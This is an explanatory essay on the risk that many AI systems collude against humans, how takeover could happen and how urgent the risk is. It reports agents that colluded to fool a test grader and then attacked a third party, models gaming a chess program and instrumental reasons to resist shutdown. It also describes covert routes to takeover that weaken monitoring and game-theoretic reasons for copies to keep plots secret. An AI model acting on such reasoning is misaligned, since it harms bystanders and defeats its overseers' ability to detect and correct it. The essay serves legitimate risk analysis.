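# The Risk That AI Systems Act Together Against Humans, and How Urgent It Is

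## What it means for AI systems to act together against humans

AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have long considered the possibility that many AI systems will act together against people. In the extreme version, the systems end up in control of human affairs and nobody can take that control back. In milder versions, a group of systems rigs a price or jointly gets around a safeguard that would have stopped any one of them. Many researchers think the extreme version is distant and therefore less urgent than the harm AI already does. Others think work on it has to start now. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "together", "against" and "long-term" in different senses.

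### Agents, copies and control

Most of the present concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how an agent works when a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) does the planning. The model proposes a step. Surrounding software carries it out, for example by running a command on a computer, and feeds the result back to the model, which proposes the next step. This loop makes the system an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question. An agent can, for example, write code, test it, rewrite it if the test fails, and run the test again.

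A trained model is a large file of numbers, and its owner can run the file as many times at once as the hardware allows. Each running process is a copy, or instance. Training costs a great deal and copying costs very little, so developers can spread the expense of one training run over millions of copies, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out. Copies of one model start with the same abilities and the same tendencies. They differ only in their instructions and in what has happened to each of them since it started. Large numbers are already routine: in July 2026 the AI company OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, for a single set of experiments, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

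Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) observed that no software agent then in existence set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. But an agent can get its goal from people and still be misaligned. For example, developers who want a good programmer may train an agent to score well on programming tests. The agent may then come to pursue the score itself, which it could get by fooling the grader.

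AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over human affairs and humans cannot win it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 30 countries back, uses the term "loss of control" for a broader and less severe category than takeover, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system could meet that description without controlling human affairs, for instance by copying itself across servers faster than anyone can delete it. According to the report, misalignment makes loss of control more likely but is not enough to cause it. The systems would also need abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a tendency to use those abilities in harmful ways. Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are.

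### From Turing's lecture to present-day agents

The idea is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1955. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could converse with each other to sharpen their wits, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. In his account, conversation improves the machines' minds, and they take control because their minds are better than ours. He did not argue that conversation would also unite them around a common interest.

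Later warnings often described a single AI system instead of several. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) sets some of these later warnings next to Turing's. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said in 1970 that once "the computers" had control, people might never get it back. By the 2020s, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks that current AI runs on, were asking about "a" superintelligence, meaning one system far beyond human ability. A single superintelligence needs no partners, so the question of collusion doesn't arise. With many systems, whether they would collude is almost the whole question, and Drexler objects that the familiar picture of "us" against "them" assumes without argument that all the capable AI systems will be on one side.

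Groups of advanced AI agents have become more common since Hammond and colleagues published their survey in February 2025, when such groups were still fairly rare. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues described organisations using agents for customer service and to write production software, with agents starting to interact with those of other organisations. They say agents' abilities began to rise rapidly in late 2024, largely because of training that rewards a model for results a computer can check, such as working code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents running on OpenClaw, which is open-source software, became popular during 2026 and have been involved in a number of security and alignment problems.

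### "Together" and "against"

Here, AI systems act together, or coordinate, when each adjusts what it does to what the others do, or to what it can expect them to do, and these adjustments produce a result that serves the systems' aims or tasks. They can do this without exchanging messages, just as two drivers who meet in a narrow lane can settle who reverses without speaking. They also do not need a conspirator's state of mind. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent. Hammond and colleagues say a system has a goal only where that helps predict what it will do, and "aim" has the same sense below.

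AI systems that act together are acting against humans when the result damages people's interests and no person in charge of the systems asked for it. A definition based only on harm would include every weapon and every fraud that uses software. Harm is still required, because otherwise the definition would cover two agents that find a harmless shortcut nobody had thought of.

Collusion is coordination among AI systems that serves them or their tasks at the expense of the people they ought to serve. Hammond and colleagues use the word similarly, for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They start from its meaning in economics and law, where it generally implies secrecy and where scholars distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. They doubt that this distinction will hold for AI systems, since agents may signal to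 each other in ways that look nothing like human communication, and two systems can reach matching decisions because they have a common origin. Secrecy is also a poor test of collusion, because agents could collude in the open, on a channel that nobody happens to read.

Collusion is one of three ways in which, on the scheme of Hammond and colleagues, a group of AI systems can fail. The other two are failures to cooperate:

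- **Miscoordination:** the systems have the same goal and still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, which in their set-up required drivers to yield to opposite sides, and had the two make way for an emergency vehicle. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.
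- **Conflict:** the systems have different goals and end up with an outcome that some of them could have improved on at no cost to the rest. In a set of simulated resource problems, such as fishing from a shared lake, even the best language models that Piatti and colleagues tried in 2024 exhausted the resource in nearly half the runs.

Conflict between AI systems can badly hurt people, in a war for example, but the systems are then acting against each other rather than together. Hammond and colleagues expect that better communication and reasoning will tend to fix miscoordination. They do not expect the same for conflict or collusion, which stem from the systems' goals and which greater ability may make worse.

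Correlated failure falls outside all three. Many systems go wrong in the same way at the same time because they are alike, without adjusting to one another. This is becoming more likely because a small number of underlying models power a large number of products, which inherit the same blind spots and security holes. Suppose that ten thousand copies of a medical assistant misread the same drug name on the same morning. Each copy would have misread it even if the others had not been running, and that is a fair test of whether coordination was involved, although the damage might look organised to a hospital. A greater variety of models would help hospitals here, whereas catching collusion requires monitoring what passes between systems.

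A swarm of agents directed by a human is a different case. One person or company may run many agents on one job, and the agents may coordinate very well. If the job is harmful, whoever set it is the one acting against others, and the agents are their tool.

### Four hard cases

Real and realistic episodes do not always fall neatly on one side of these lines. The table sets four of them against the conditions.

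| Case | Do the systems adjust to one another? | Does the result serve their aims or tasks? | Does it harm people? | Did it happen without a human asking for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pricing programs keep prices high without exchanging messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Trading programs crash a market | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| One fraudster runs a thousand bots | Yes, if the bots respond to each other | Yes | Yes | No |
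| Agents help each other cheat on a test and harm a third party on the way | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, two petrol stations each let a program that learns from results set their prices. Each program learns that when it cuts its price the other soon does too, and that when it keeps its price high the other does the same. Both settle at the high price. Economists have found strong evidence of this pattern at German petrol stations. The programs have adjusted to each other and earned more, and drivers have paid for it. It is less clear whether the owners intended this. They asked for profit and may never have thought of collusion, which such programs can learn without any developer intending it. If an owner notices what is happening and leaves the program running, the case starts to become ordinary human wrongdoing. Each program also serves its own owner faithfully, while customers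 bear the loss. "The people they ought to serve" therefore has to include the people whom competition exists to protect, or the definition would leave out the standard example of collusion.

AI systems can adjust to each other's behavior without acting together. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until the price of a biology textbook reached about $24 million, although neither seller stood to gain from it.

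The market crash has the same defect on a larger scale. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with trading volume almost eight times what it had been at the same time the previous day. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The programs adjusted to one another to some extent, since they were responding to prices that other programs had just moved. But Hammond and colleagues also attribute crashes of this type to correlated failure, in which programs with similar strategies respond to the same signal and all sell at once. In neither case were the programs working together toward a result. The crash is relevant to AI risk because it is evidence that fast systems can do great damage before a person can react, but it is not evidence that AI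 systems will act together.

The fraudster's bots may coordinate more tightly than anything else in the table. They can vouch for each other's fake reviews and pass a promising victim from one bot to the next. But a human chose the victims, so this is misuse of AI. It would no longer be only misuse if the bots began to do something the fraudster had not asked for and would not want, such as hiding part of the takings. They would then be acting against the fraudster as well as the victims.

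The cheating agents meet every condition. In the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in giving them the task. METR found that the attack grew out of a joint effort to fool the program that scored the test. In their recorded reasoning, the agents mentioned that the effort was useful and that they were generally inclined to help "peers". They also recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined in anyway. METR did not report that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face or people in general. The agents targeted the company because its servers might hold clues about the scoring program.

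AI systems can therefore act together against humans without being hostile to them. The petrol programs have no representation of drivers to be hostile towards, and the agents in July were trying to get a test score. It is enough that the systems gain from acting together and give too little weight to the people this harms. Even a takeover could, in principle, happen because control was useful for the systems' tasks. The definition deliberately does not specify scale. It covers both a few extra cents on a litre of petrol and the permanent loss of human control, so a claim that "AI collusion" is distant or already here means little unless it specifies the scale.

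### Near-term and long-term risk

Near-term risks are harms that AI already causes, or that people expect within a few years from systems much like today's. Long-term risks are harms that people expect only from AI that is much more capable, or much more widely relied on, than today's. By these definitions, price collusion is a near-term risk and takeover is a long-term one.

In ordinary speech, a "long-term" risk is one that is many years away, but the term can also mean a risk that needs much more capable systems. The two meanings pick out roughly the same risks when progress is slow. When capability grows quickly, a risk that needs much more capable systems can still arrive soon. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues called discussion of goals and abilities that arise only at the level of a group "quite speculative" for advanced agents, and knew of no case among such agents that posed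 an obvious risk. Seventeen months later, the agents in the OpenAI test together reached milestones that, in METR's judgement, even long-running single agents of similar ability would probably not have reached. A reader in early 2025 would have been right to think that such behaviour needed better agents than existed then, but wrong to think it was a problem for the 2030s.

For that reason, "long-term" refers here to the level of capability or reliance that a harm requires. The term doesn't specify when the harm would happen or how urgent the risk is. Urgency depends on how much people lose by acting later instead of now.

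## How many AI systems together could take control from humans

A takeover goes well beyond a serious accident. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes AI systems that call the shots on Earth as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen who wanted to stop the US military. (Paul Christiano headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026.) The argument that many systems could jointly reach that position has six premises:

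1. AI systems match skilled humans at most work.
2. They run in very large numbers.
3. Many of them share aims that conflict with human interests.
4. They can act jointly.
5. They hold real power, or can gain it.
6. Humans notice too late, or notice and cannot respond.

An open seizure of power requires all six premises to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, arrives at 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% each, the result is under 2%. Moderate disagreement about each premise therefore produces large disagreement about the conclusion. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of a similar argument how likely power-seeking AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025) reports that their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

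### Numbers instead of genius

The older argument for takeover relied on a single, overwhelmingly intelligent system. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described such a system as having "cognitive superpowers" that would let it improve itself, hack almost anything, manipulate people and invent weapons. Readers who doubted that any system could be that intelligent could reject the argument. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AI could take control without these superpowers.

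Karnofsky imagines AI systems about as capable as a person who works remotely from a computer, and asks what would happen if a great many of them all wanted humans out of power. He compares them to the people of another planet, highly skilled, nearly as numerous as we are and multiplying fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. This would be alarming even if none of them were a genius. Karnofsky leaves open why the systems would want humans out of power, so his essay supports the premises about numbers, power and human response, but he assumes hostile aims and joint action.

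The numbers come from the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same amount of computing to run copies:

copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

The values in this example are invented but plausible. Training a model uses 10²⁶ operations. Each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, takes 4×10¹¹ operations to produce, and a copy of the model produces ten tokens a second, so it uses 4×10¹² operations a second. A year has about 3.15×10⁷ seconds, so a copy that never stops uses about 1.26×10²⁰ operations in a year. The 10²⁶ operations used for training would therefore be enough to run about 790,000 copies for a year.

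The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. A copy that works ten times as fast needs ten times as much computing power, so the chips could run only 79,000 such copies. If the training run took only three months, the same chips could do four times as much computing in a full year and run about 3.2 million copies at the original speed.

Karnofsky himself assumed a system that would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train, and use 10¹⁴ operations a second to run each copy. He took the computing figures from Ajeya Cotra's report estimating how much computing human-level AI would need. His training run is 10,000 times as large as the one above and each copy needs 25 times as much computing, so he gets 400 times as many copies, or roughly 300 million. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expected the number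 to grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

The research group Epoch AI has since published estimates based on hardware instead of an imagined training run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many top-end Nvidia chips those shipments would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They estimated that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a full-time employee,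 so the agents on the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay these numbers and that the quality of agents' work varies. But Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times over a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. That figure comes from modelling, and in a check on one real model, the newest Nvidia hardware delivered about half the predicted throughput, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A shortfall of that size matters little here. When Karnofsky wrote, the AI populations he described seemed likely to arrive in the mid-2030s, but the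 hardware to run something close to them may exist by the end of 2027. The agents running on it may still be less able than he assumed.

### What the numbers leave out

High scores on coding tests don't show that agents match skilled staff at most work. Ramez Naam writes in his October 2026 essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI's models have needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores would suggest. This is the best objection to the premise about skill, but it may well stop applying as AI systems improve. Fenwick and Qureshi cite a METR finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete was doubling every seven months. A takeover also doesn't require competence at every job, since hacking, programming and persuasion would matter much more than skills like bookkeeping.

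Naam mainly disputes the inference that many agents would have great collective ability. He accepts that more agents finish more jobs, but denies that they become much better at hard problems. The experiments he collects mostly show returns that are logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase adds the same gain, so going from 10,000 agents to 100,000 helps no more than going from 1,000 to 10,000 did. He also reports that OpenAI now uses 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but runs only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. About 10,000 OpenAI agents working at the same time solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. Naam points out that we can't tell from the number of agents what the last 9,000 contributed.

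This weakens some parts of the takeover argument more than others. Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents, and much of what Karnofsky describes is independent jobs, such as winning over many different people or earning money in many different markets. But inventing a weapon that no army can counter is a hard research problem, and there Naam's evidence does count against Karnofsky. That evidence matters less if each agent also gets better, as agents have been doing.

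Another difficulty is that nearly all these agents would be working for somebody. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so there is little idle computing for agents to use. If a hundred million agents spent their time plotting, they would have to neglect their paid jobs or do both and slow down, and customers would complain. The number that could secretly work against humans is therefore much smaller than the total, at least until the systems no longer need to hide.

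### Aims that conflict with ours

If training gives a model a wrong aim, every copy of the model has it. Fenwick and Qureshi describe two ways training can go wrong. In specification gaming, a system follows the letter of its instructions but not their intent. For example, some models told to win at chess hacked the game program so that it declared checkmate. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an aim that works in training but leads to the wrong behaviour elsewhere. One AI system trained to win a simple racing game instead learned to grab a coin that always lay on its route. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the system veered off to get it and sometimes lost.

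According to the argument, even a system whose goal is to get a coin could come into conflict with human control through instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any long-term aim. A system with a goal years away has reasons to stay switched on, keep people from changing its goal, and acquire resources. People who don't like the goal will want to switch the system off or retrain it, so it has a reason to take away their ability to do so beforehand.

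The misaligned aims documented so far are mostly small and short-lived. An agent that only wants a high score on a test has no goal left once the test is over, and no reason to take control of a government. Even Christiano, who thinks the danger is acute, says that the agents in the July 2026 incident neither saw humans as obstacles to overcome nor had the ambition to take over completely.

Part of the reply is that developers want systems that pursue long-term aims, because such systems would be worth a lot of money. Christiano adds that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in August 2026 that short-sighted agents cooperating without authorisation might badly damage security or gain a lasting foothold inside an AI company, and that later systems with larger aims could take advantage of either. These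 are good reasons to expect trouble, but no one has yet seen a large group of AI systems that share a long-term aim of ruling people. Of the six premises, this one has the least direct evidence.

Sharing an aim also takes more than wanting the same thing. A thousand applicants for one job all want it, so they compete. A thousand copies of an AI system that each want a high score for themselves might compete too. Whether they would help each other anyway is the question in premise 4, which needs separate discussion.

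### Power, and the people who run the power stations

AI systems could gain power because people give it to them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* argues that systems can more easily gather the resources to disempower humans once they fill crucial roles in the economy. People could hand over power more directly in the armed forces, and War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* urges defence ministries to act before swarms of agents enter the chain of command.

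AI systems might also take control themselves. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to seize the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe, but it would fall far short of takeover in Christiano's sense, because governments, armies and the people who repair computers would still be there.

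The strongest objection to an AI takeover is that AI systems depend on humans to make their chips, maintain their buildings and generate their electricity. Newer chips need far less power per agent. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the latest Nvidia hardware ran about 61,400 agents per megawatt in one test. At that rate, 100 million agents would draw about 1.6 gigawatts, somewhat more than a large nuclear reactor produces. So a workforce comparable to a large country's would depend on a few very big buildings and the power lines that feed them. The supply of parts is just as vulnerable. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* notes that memory for AI chips is already scarce and that the manufacturer Micron expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and 2028. AI systems that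 turned against all humans at once would probably run short of electricity within days and of working chips within years.

Karnofsky concedes that humans' ability to switch AI systems off would make it harder for the systems to take control, but he argues that a large population of them would look for somewhere safe from shutdown before acting openly. Human allies, whether paid, threatened or deceived, could own the property. Alternatively, the systems could stay on a company's servers and pretend to do its work. Fenwick and Qureshi add that AI labour might speed up robotics enough for machines to take over physical work surprisingly soon, and that by then switching the systems off might bring down the economy.

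AI systems physically depend on people, so they cannot dispense with them until machines can mine, build, repair and generate power on their own, and nothing close to that exists. They might still be able to rule people, since rulers have always depended on those they rule. A dictator needs engineers to run the power stations, and they do so for wages, out of fear, or because they see no alternative. AI systems that controlled enough money, information or weapons could perhaps get people to work for them for the same reasons. Humans could still turn the machines off, but they would have to know which ones, agree to do it, and accept losing whatever the machines were doing for them. The potential loss grows each year as people rely on AI for more.

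### Whether people would notice in time

Karnofsky expects some warning before a takeover attempt but doubts that the warning would be enough. He observes that in revolutions and civil wars, people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together.

By contrast, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that control methods that already existed would have prevented the July 2026 attack if OpenAI had used them. On this view, the attack is stronger evidence that companies are careless than that AI can't be controlled. The essay expresses cautious optimism that control can keep up with more capable agents if companies invest in it, though it does not call the problem solved. It also calls for laws that hold companies accountable for what their agents do.

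The reply is that the companies are careless. A former OpenAI safety researcher writes in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that OpenAI failed to respond adequately to three alarms, and that Anthropic and Meta noticed hacking incidents by their own agents only after OpenAI's became public. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected unusual activity and connected it to that attack.

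The two sides are closer than they sound, because one describes what companies could do and the other describes what they did. People have more direct control over this premise than over any of the others, since money, rules and attention can make it false. Making it false gets harder as the agents improve, because the alarms that companies missed this summer came from agents that were not trying very hard to hide from them.

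### Three routes

The premises fit together differently depending on how control is supposed to change hands.

| Route | Do the systems need to coordinate? | Do their aims have to conflict with ours? | Who keeps the power and chips coming? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open seizure of power | Yes, on a very large scale and at the right moment | Yes | The systems have to defend the supply, replace it or force people to maintain it |
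| Through the AI company | Yes, among copies and with later models | Yes | The company, without knowing whom it is serving |
| Gradual loss of control | No joint plan; ordinary trade is enough | No; each system may serve its owner faithfully | People, with less and less say |

In Karnofsky's scenario of an open seizure of control, AI systems spread through the economy and mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. They act together once they can win. A premature attempt by a few would alert everyone, so the systems all have to wait and then act at about the same time. Fenwick and Qureshi distinguish a version in which the systems are copies of a single model from one in which different advanced systems decide to unite. The second requires much more agreement among the systems, but it would leave humans with fewer AI systems on their side. Both versions end in open conflict,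 when people have the most reason to shut the systems down.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whose earlier report Karnofsky used for his numbers, described a quieter route to control after she helped investigate the July 2026 incident. In her scenario, agents first set up a group of copies that keeps running inside the AI company without permission and without anyone noticing. The group draws in newer, more capable models as the company builds them, and it weakens the monitoring that could expose it. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to agents, including developing the next AI, until the group effectively runs the company. If governments and armed forces depend on the company's systems by then, the group could gain control of much more than the company.

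NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier. She meant how far the agents' behaviour had come along this route, not a probability. She thinks agents will probably be able to take the first step within six months, and calls the rest plausible.

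Her route deals with the physical objection, because the company goes on buying the chips and paying the electricity bill. But the secret has to last for months. The agents in July were mainly trying to fool a program that scored their test. Hiding from a company's staff who are looking for exactly this is much harder, and each new model would have to take the group's side instead of reporting it.

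Humans could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it. In the first half of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano supposed that AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, while things they can't easily measure fall behind. A police force could use an AI system to reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and a company could raise customers' reported satisfaction without doing them any good. Each system does what its owner asked, and for a while most of the numbers improve. Eventually people have trouble telling what is going on, and their attempts to correct it depend on the same systems and measurements. In the essay's more violent second half, some systems have come to seek influence for its own sake. A local shock causes a few of them to fail, the disturbance spreads, and more systems fail as conditions get stranger. This scenario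 requires hostile aims but no agreed plan, so it is closer to correlated failure than to a conspiracy.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described the problem as one of the whole economy rather than of single systems in *What multipolar failure looks like* (2021). In his main story, companies automate their management one after another because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too quickly for people to follow. People get richer at first. But the companies aim to produce, and over time they use up things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they can no longer stop it. Critch argues that repairing one system would not help much. If a company slowed down to look after people, a competitor would take its place, and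 the process would continue whichever systems carried it out.

The companies in Critch's story adjust to one another much as the petrol stations' pricing programs do, but across the whole economy. They need no common loyalty or secrecy. The story's weak point is its assumption that governments, which already regulate farmland and water, would not intervene until it was too late. Good evidence that AI systems will not take each other's side would count heavily against both an open seizure of power and Cotra's route, but hardly at all against Critch's story, because competition between the systems drives it.

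## Whether AI systems would side with each other

Both an open seizure of power and Cotra's quieter route through an AI company fail if enough AI systems refuse to take part or warn people. A system that learns of such a plot can join it, refuse and keep quiet, or inform humans. A plot can survive many refusals, but one clear warning may end it if somebody acts on the warning. So the premise that AI systems can act jointly depends on how often they would inform on one another and how people would respond.

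### Conditions that help or disrupt collusion

People could use a second AI system to check the answers of a very capable one they don't trust. AI safety researchers have often objected that such systems would collude, so ten untrustworthy systems would be no safer than one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) answers that collusion is fragile because it needs particular conditions, most of which are chosen by the people who build the systems. Drexler recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

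His 2019 list had five conditions on each side. The 2025 restatement has six, because it treats communication as a condition of its own.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
| --- | --- |
| Only a few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| Collusion works even if some systems stay out | One defector is enough to ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ, and their aims may be opposed |
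| Any system can communicate with any other | Information passes through only a few channels |
| They decide repeatedly and can see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little of what the others do |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about the situation they are in |

Whether AI systems could collude depends on much the same conditions as whether a cartel of companies holds together. Three companies can watch each other more easily than three hundred can. Companies that meet in the market every week can also punish a member that cheats, but a system that answers one question and remembers nothing afterwards can neither punish others nor be deterred by punishment. To collude, a system also has to know that other systems would collude, and that they know the same about it. Otherwise it risks proposing collusion to a system that would report it.

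Suppose a city asks AI systems to design a water-treatment plant, and one of them hides a weakness in its design that it could exploit later. Under Drexler's plan, several other systems submit rival designs, and a separate group of critics looks for faults in all of them. The designer can't communicate with the critics and doesn't know their goals. To succeed, it needs every critic to miss the weakness or keep quiet, but each critic benefits from reporting it.

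Drexler also argued that builders would want most of this anyway. Competition between different systems produces better answers, and different critics catch more mistakes. Engineers limit the connections between components to avoid unwanted dependencies. Applying the same fixed model to each new problem gives stable results and, as a side effect, leaves the system with no memory of earlier problems. In 2025 he extended the design to whole organisations. AI systems compete to propose plans, and humans choose among the plans with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents then carry out the steps while other systems monitor them and report to people.

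This claim about engineering holds up less well today than the conditions themselves. Drexler's argument was about systems that answer questions, but companies now run agents that work for days, remember what they have done and often work in teams. Copying one good model is also far cheaper than training ten different ones. In the July 2026 incident, about 95% of the agents were instances of a single model, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had in some cases included collaborating with other agents. That is close to the left-hand column of the table, and OpenAI got there by doing what was convenient. None of this refutes the narrower claim that a builder worried about collusion could choose the right-hand column, but builders will probably have to choose it deliberately and sometimes pay more for it.

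### How many informers it takes

Drexler's first condition is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose n AI systems know about a plot, and each independently informs humans with probability 1%. (The figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one.) The plot stays secret only if all n keep quiet:

probability of secrecy = 0.99ⁿ

If AI systems decided independently and each had a 99% chance of keeping a plot secret, ten systems would keep the secret 90% of the time, a hundred 37% of the time, and a thousand only 0.004% of the time. So even systems this loyal would almost never keep a large conspiracy secret.

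Now suppose that all n systems are copies that always make the same decision. There is then a 1% chance that they all inform and a 99% chance that none does, however many there are.

Real copies fall somewhere between deciding identically and deciding independently, because their instructions and histories differ and models usually choose their words with some randomness. The chance that a plot stays secret depends on how many independent decisions the group makes. If a thousand systems run on five different models, and all copies of a model decide alike, the group makes five independent decisions. If each decision has a 99% chance of keeping the plot secret, the plot stays secret with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

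A developer can remain vulnerable to collusion even when copies of its model behave quite differently from one another. Suppose there is a 90% chance that training has produced a model that never informs, and a 10% chance that it has produced one whose copies each inform independently 10% of the time. Each copy then informs with probability 1% on average, as before. But a plot among a thousand copies stays secret about 90% of the time, because it fails only if training produced the second kind of model. Large numbers disrupt collusion only when the systems also differ, so the conditions in the first and third rows of Drexler's table aren't effective separately.

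Systems that merely refuse to join a plot help humans less than systems that inform on it. Suppose 1% of systems still object, but nine out of ten objectors just decline to take part. Each system then informs with probability 0.1%, so the chance that the plot stays secret among n systems is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% for a hundred systems and 37% for a thousand. If the plot needs every system, however, a refusal stops it as surely as a warning does, and it succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ even if nobody informs. That is Drexler's second condition, and it is why he wants designs in which one honest critic can block a bad answer. An armed seizure of power would be different, since 990 systems out of a thousand would probably be enough.

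Warnings also have to work on people. If humans act on one warning in ten, at random, each system produces an effective warning with probability 0.1%, so the figures are again 90% and 37%. More informers can make up for this sort of inattention. They can't make up for a company that ignores all warnings for the same reason, for instance because taking them seriously would delay a product. If there is a 50% chance of that, the plot goes ahead with probability

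1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

which is 68% for a hundred systems and 50% for a thousand. It never drops below 50%, however many systems inform.

| Assumption | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each system informs independently, probability 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| All are copies that decide alike | 99% | 99% |
| Five groups of copies, each deciding alike | 95% | 95% |
| Nine in ten objectors refuse but don't inform | 90% | 37% |
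| People act on one warning in ten, at random | 90% | 37% |
| 50% chance that people ignore every warning | 68% | 50% |

The figures give the chance that no effective warning stops the plot.

The last two rows are plausible. OpenAI had an outage and a security investigation in the first week of July 2026, but neither prevented the attack days later. When thousands of agents are running, another AI system will often be the first to read a warning. METR used an OpenAI model to review the agents' records and found that it often uncritically adopted the agents' point of view. Such an overseer might fail to pass on a warning even if it had not agreed to cooperate with the agents.

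If each system had a 50% chance of informing on the others, rather than 1%, ten independent systems would keep a secret about 0.1% of the time. Training AI systems to report each other could therefore be very effective even in small groups, as long as the systems differ. If they were copies that all made the same decision, there would still be a 50% chance that none of them informed.

### Why copies might choose silence

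Copies of an AI system that all make the same choice could all choose to inform on each other, so making the same choice doesn't make them loyal. The claim that they would keep quiet needs a further argument, and the usual one starts from the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose humans suspect two AI systems, A and B, of hiding something and offer a reward for information. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

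| | B stays silent | B informs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A informs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 5 by informing and 3 by staying silent. If B informs, A gets 1 by informing and 0 by staying silent. Informing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both inform and get 1 each. Each would have gotten 3 if both had stayed silent. The humans offered the reward so that both would inform.

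But if A and B are exact copies in identical situations, they will act the same way, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each. A copy that reasons this way stays silent, because both copies do better when both stay silent than when neither does.

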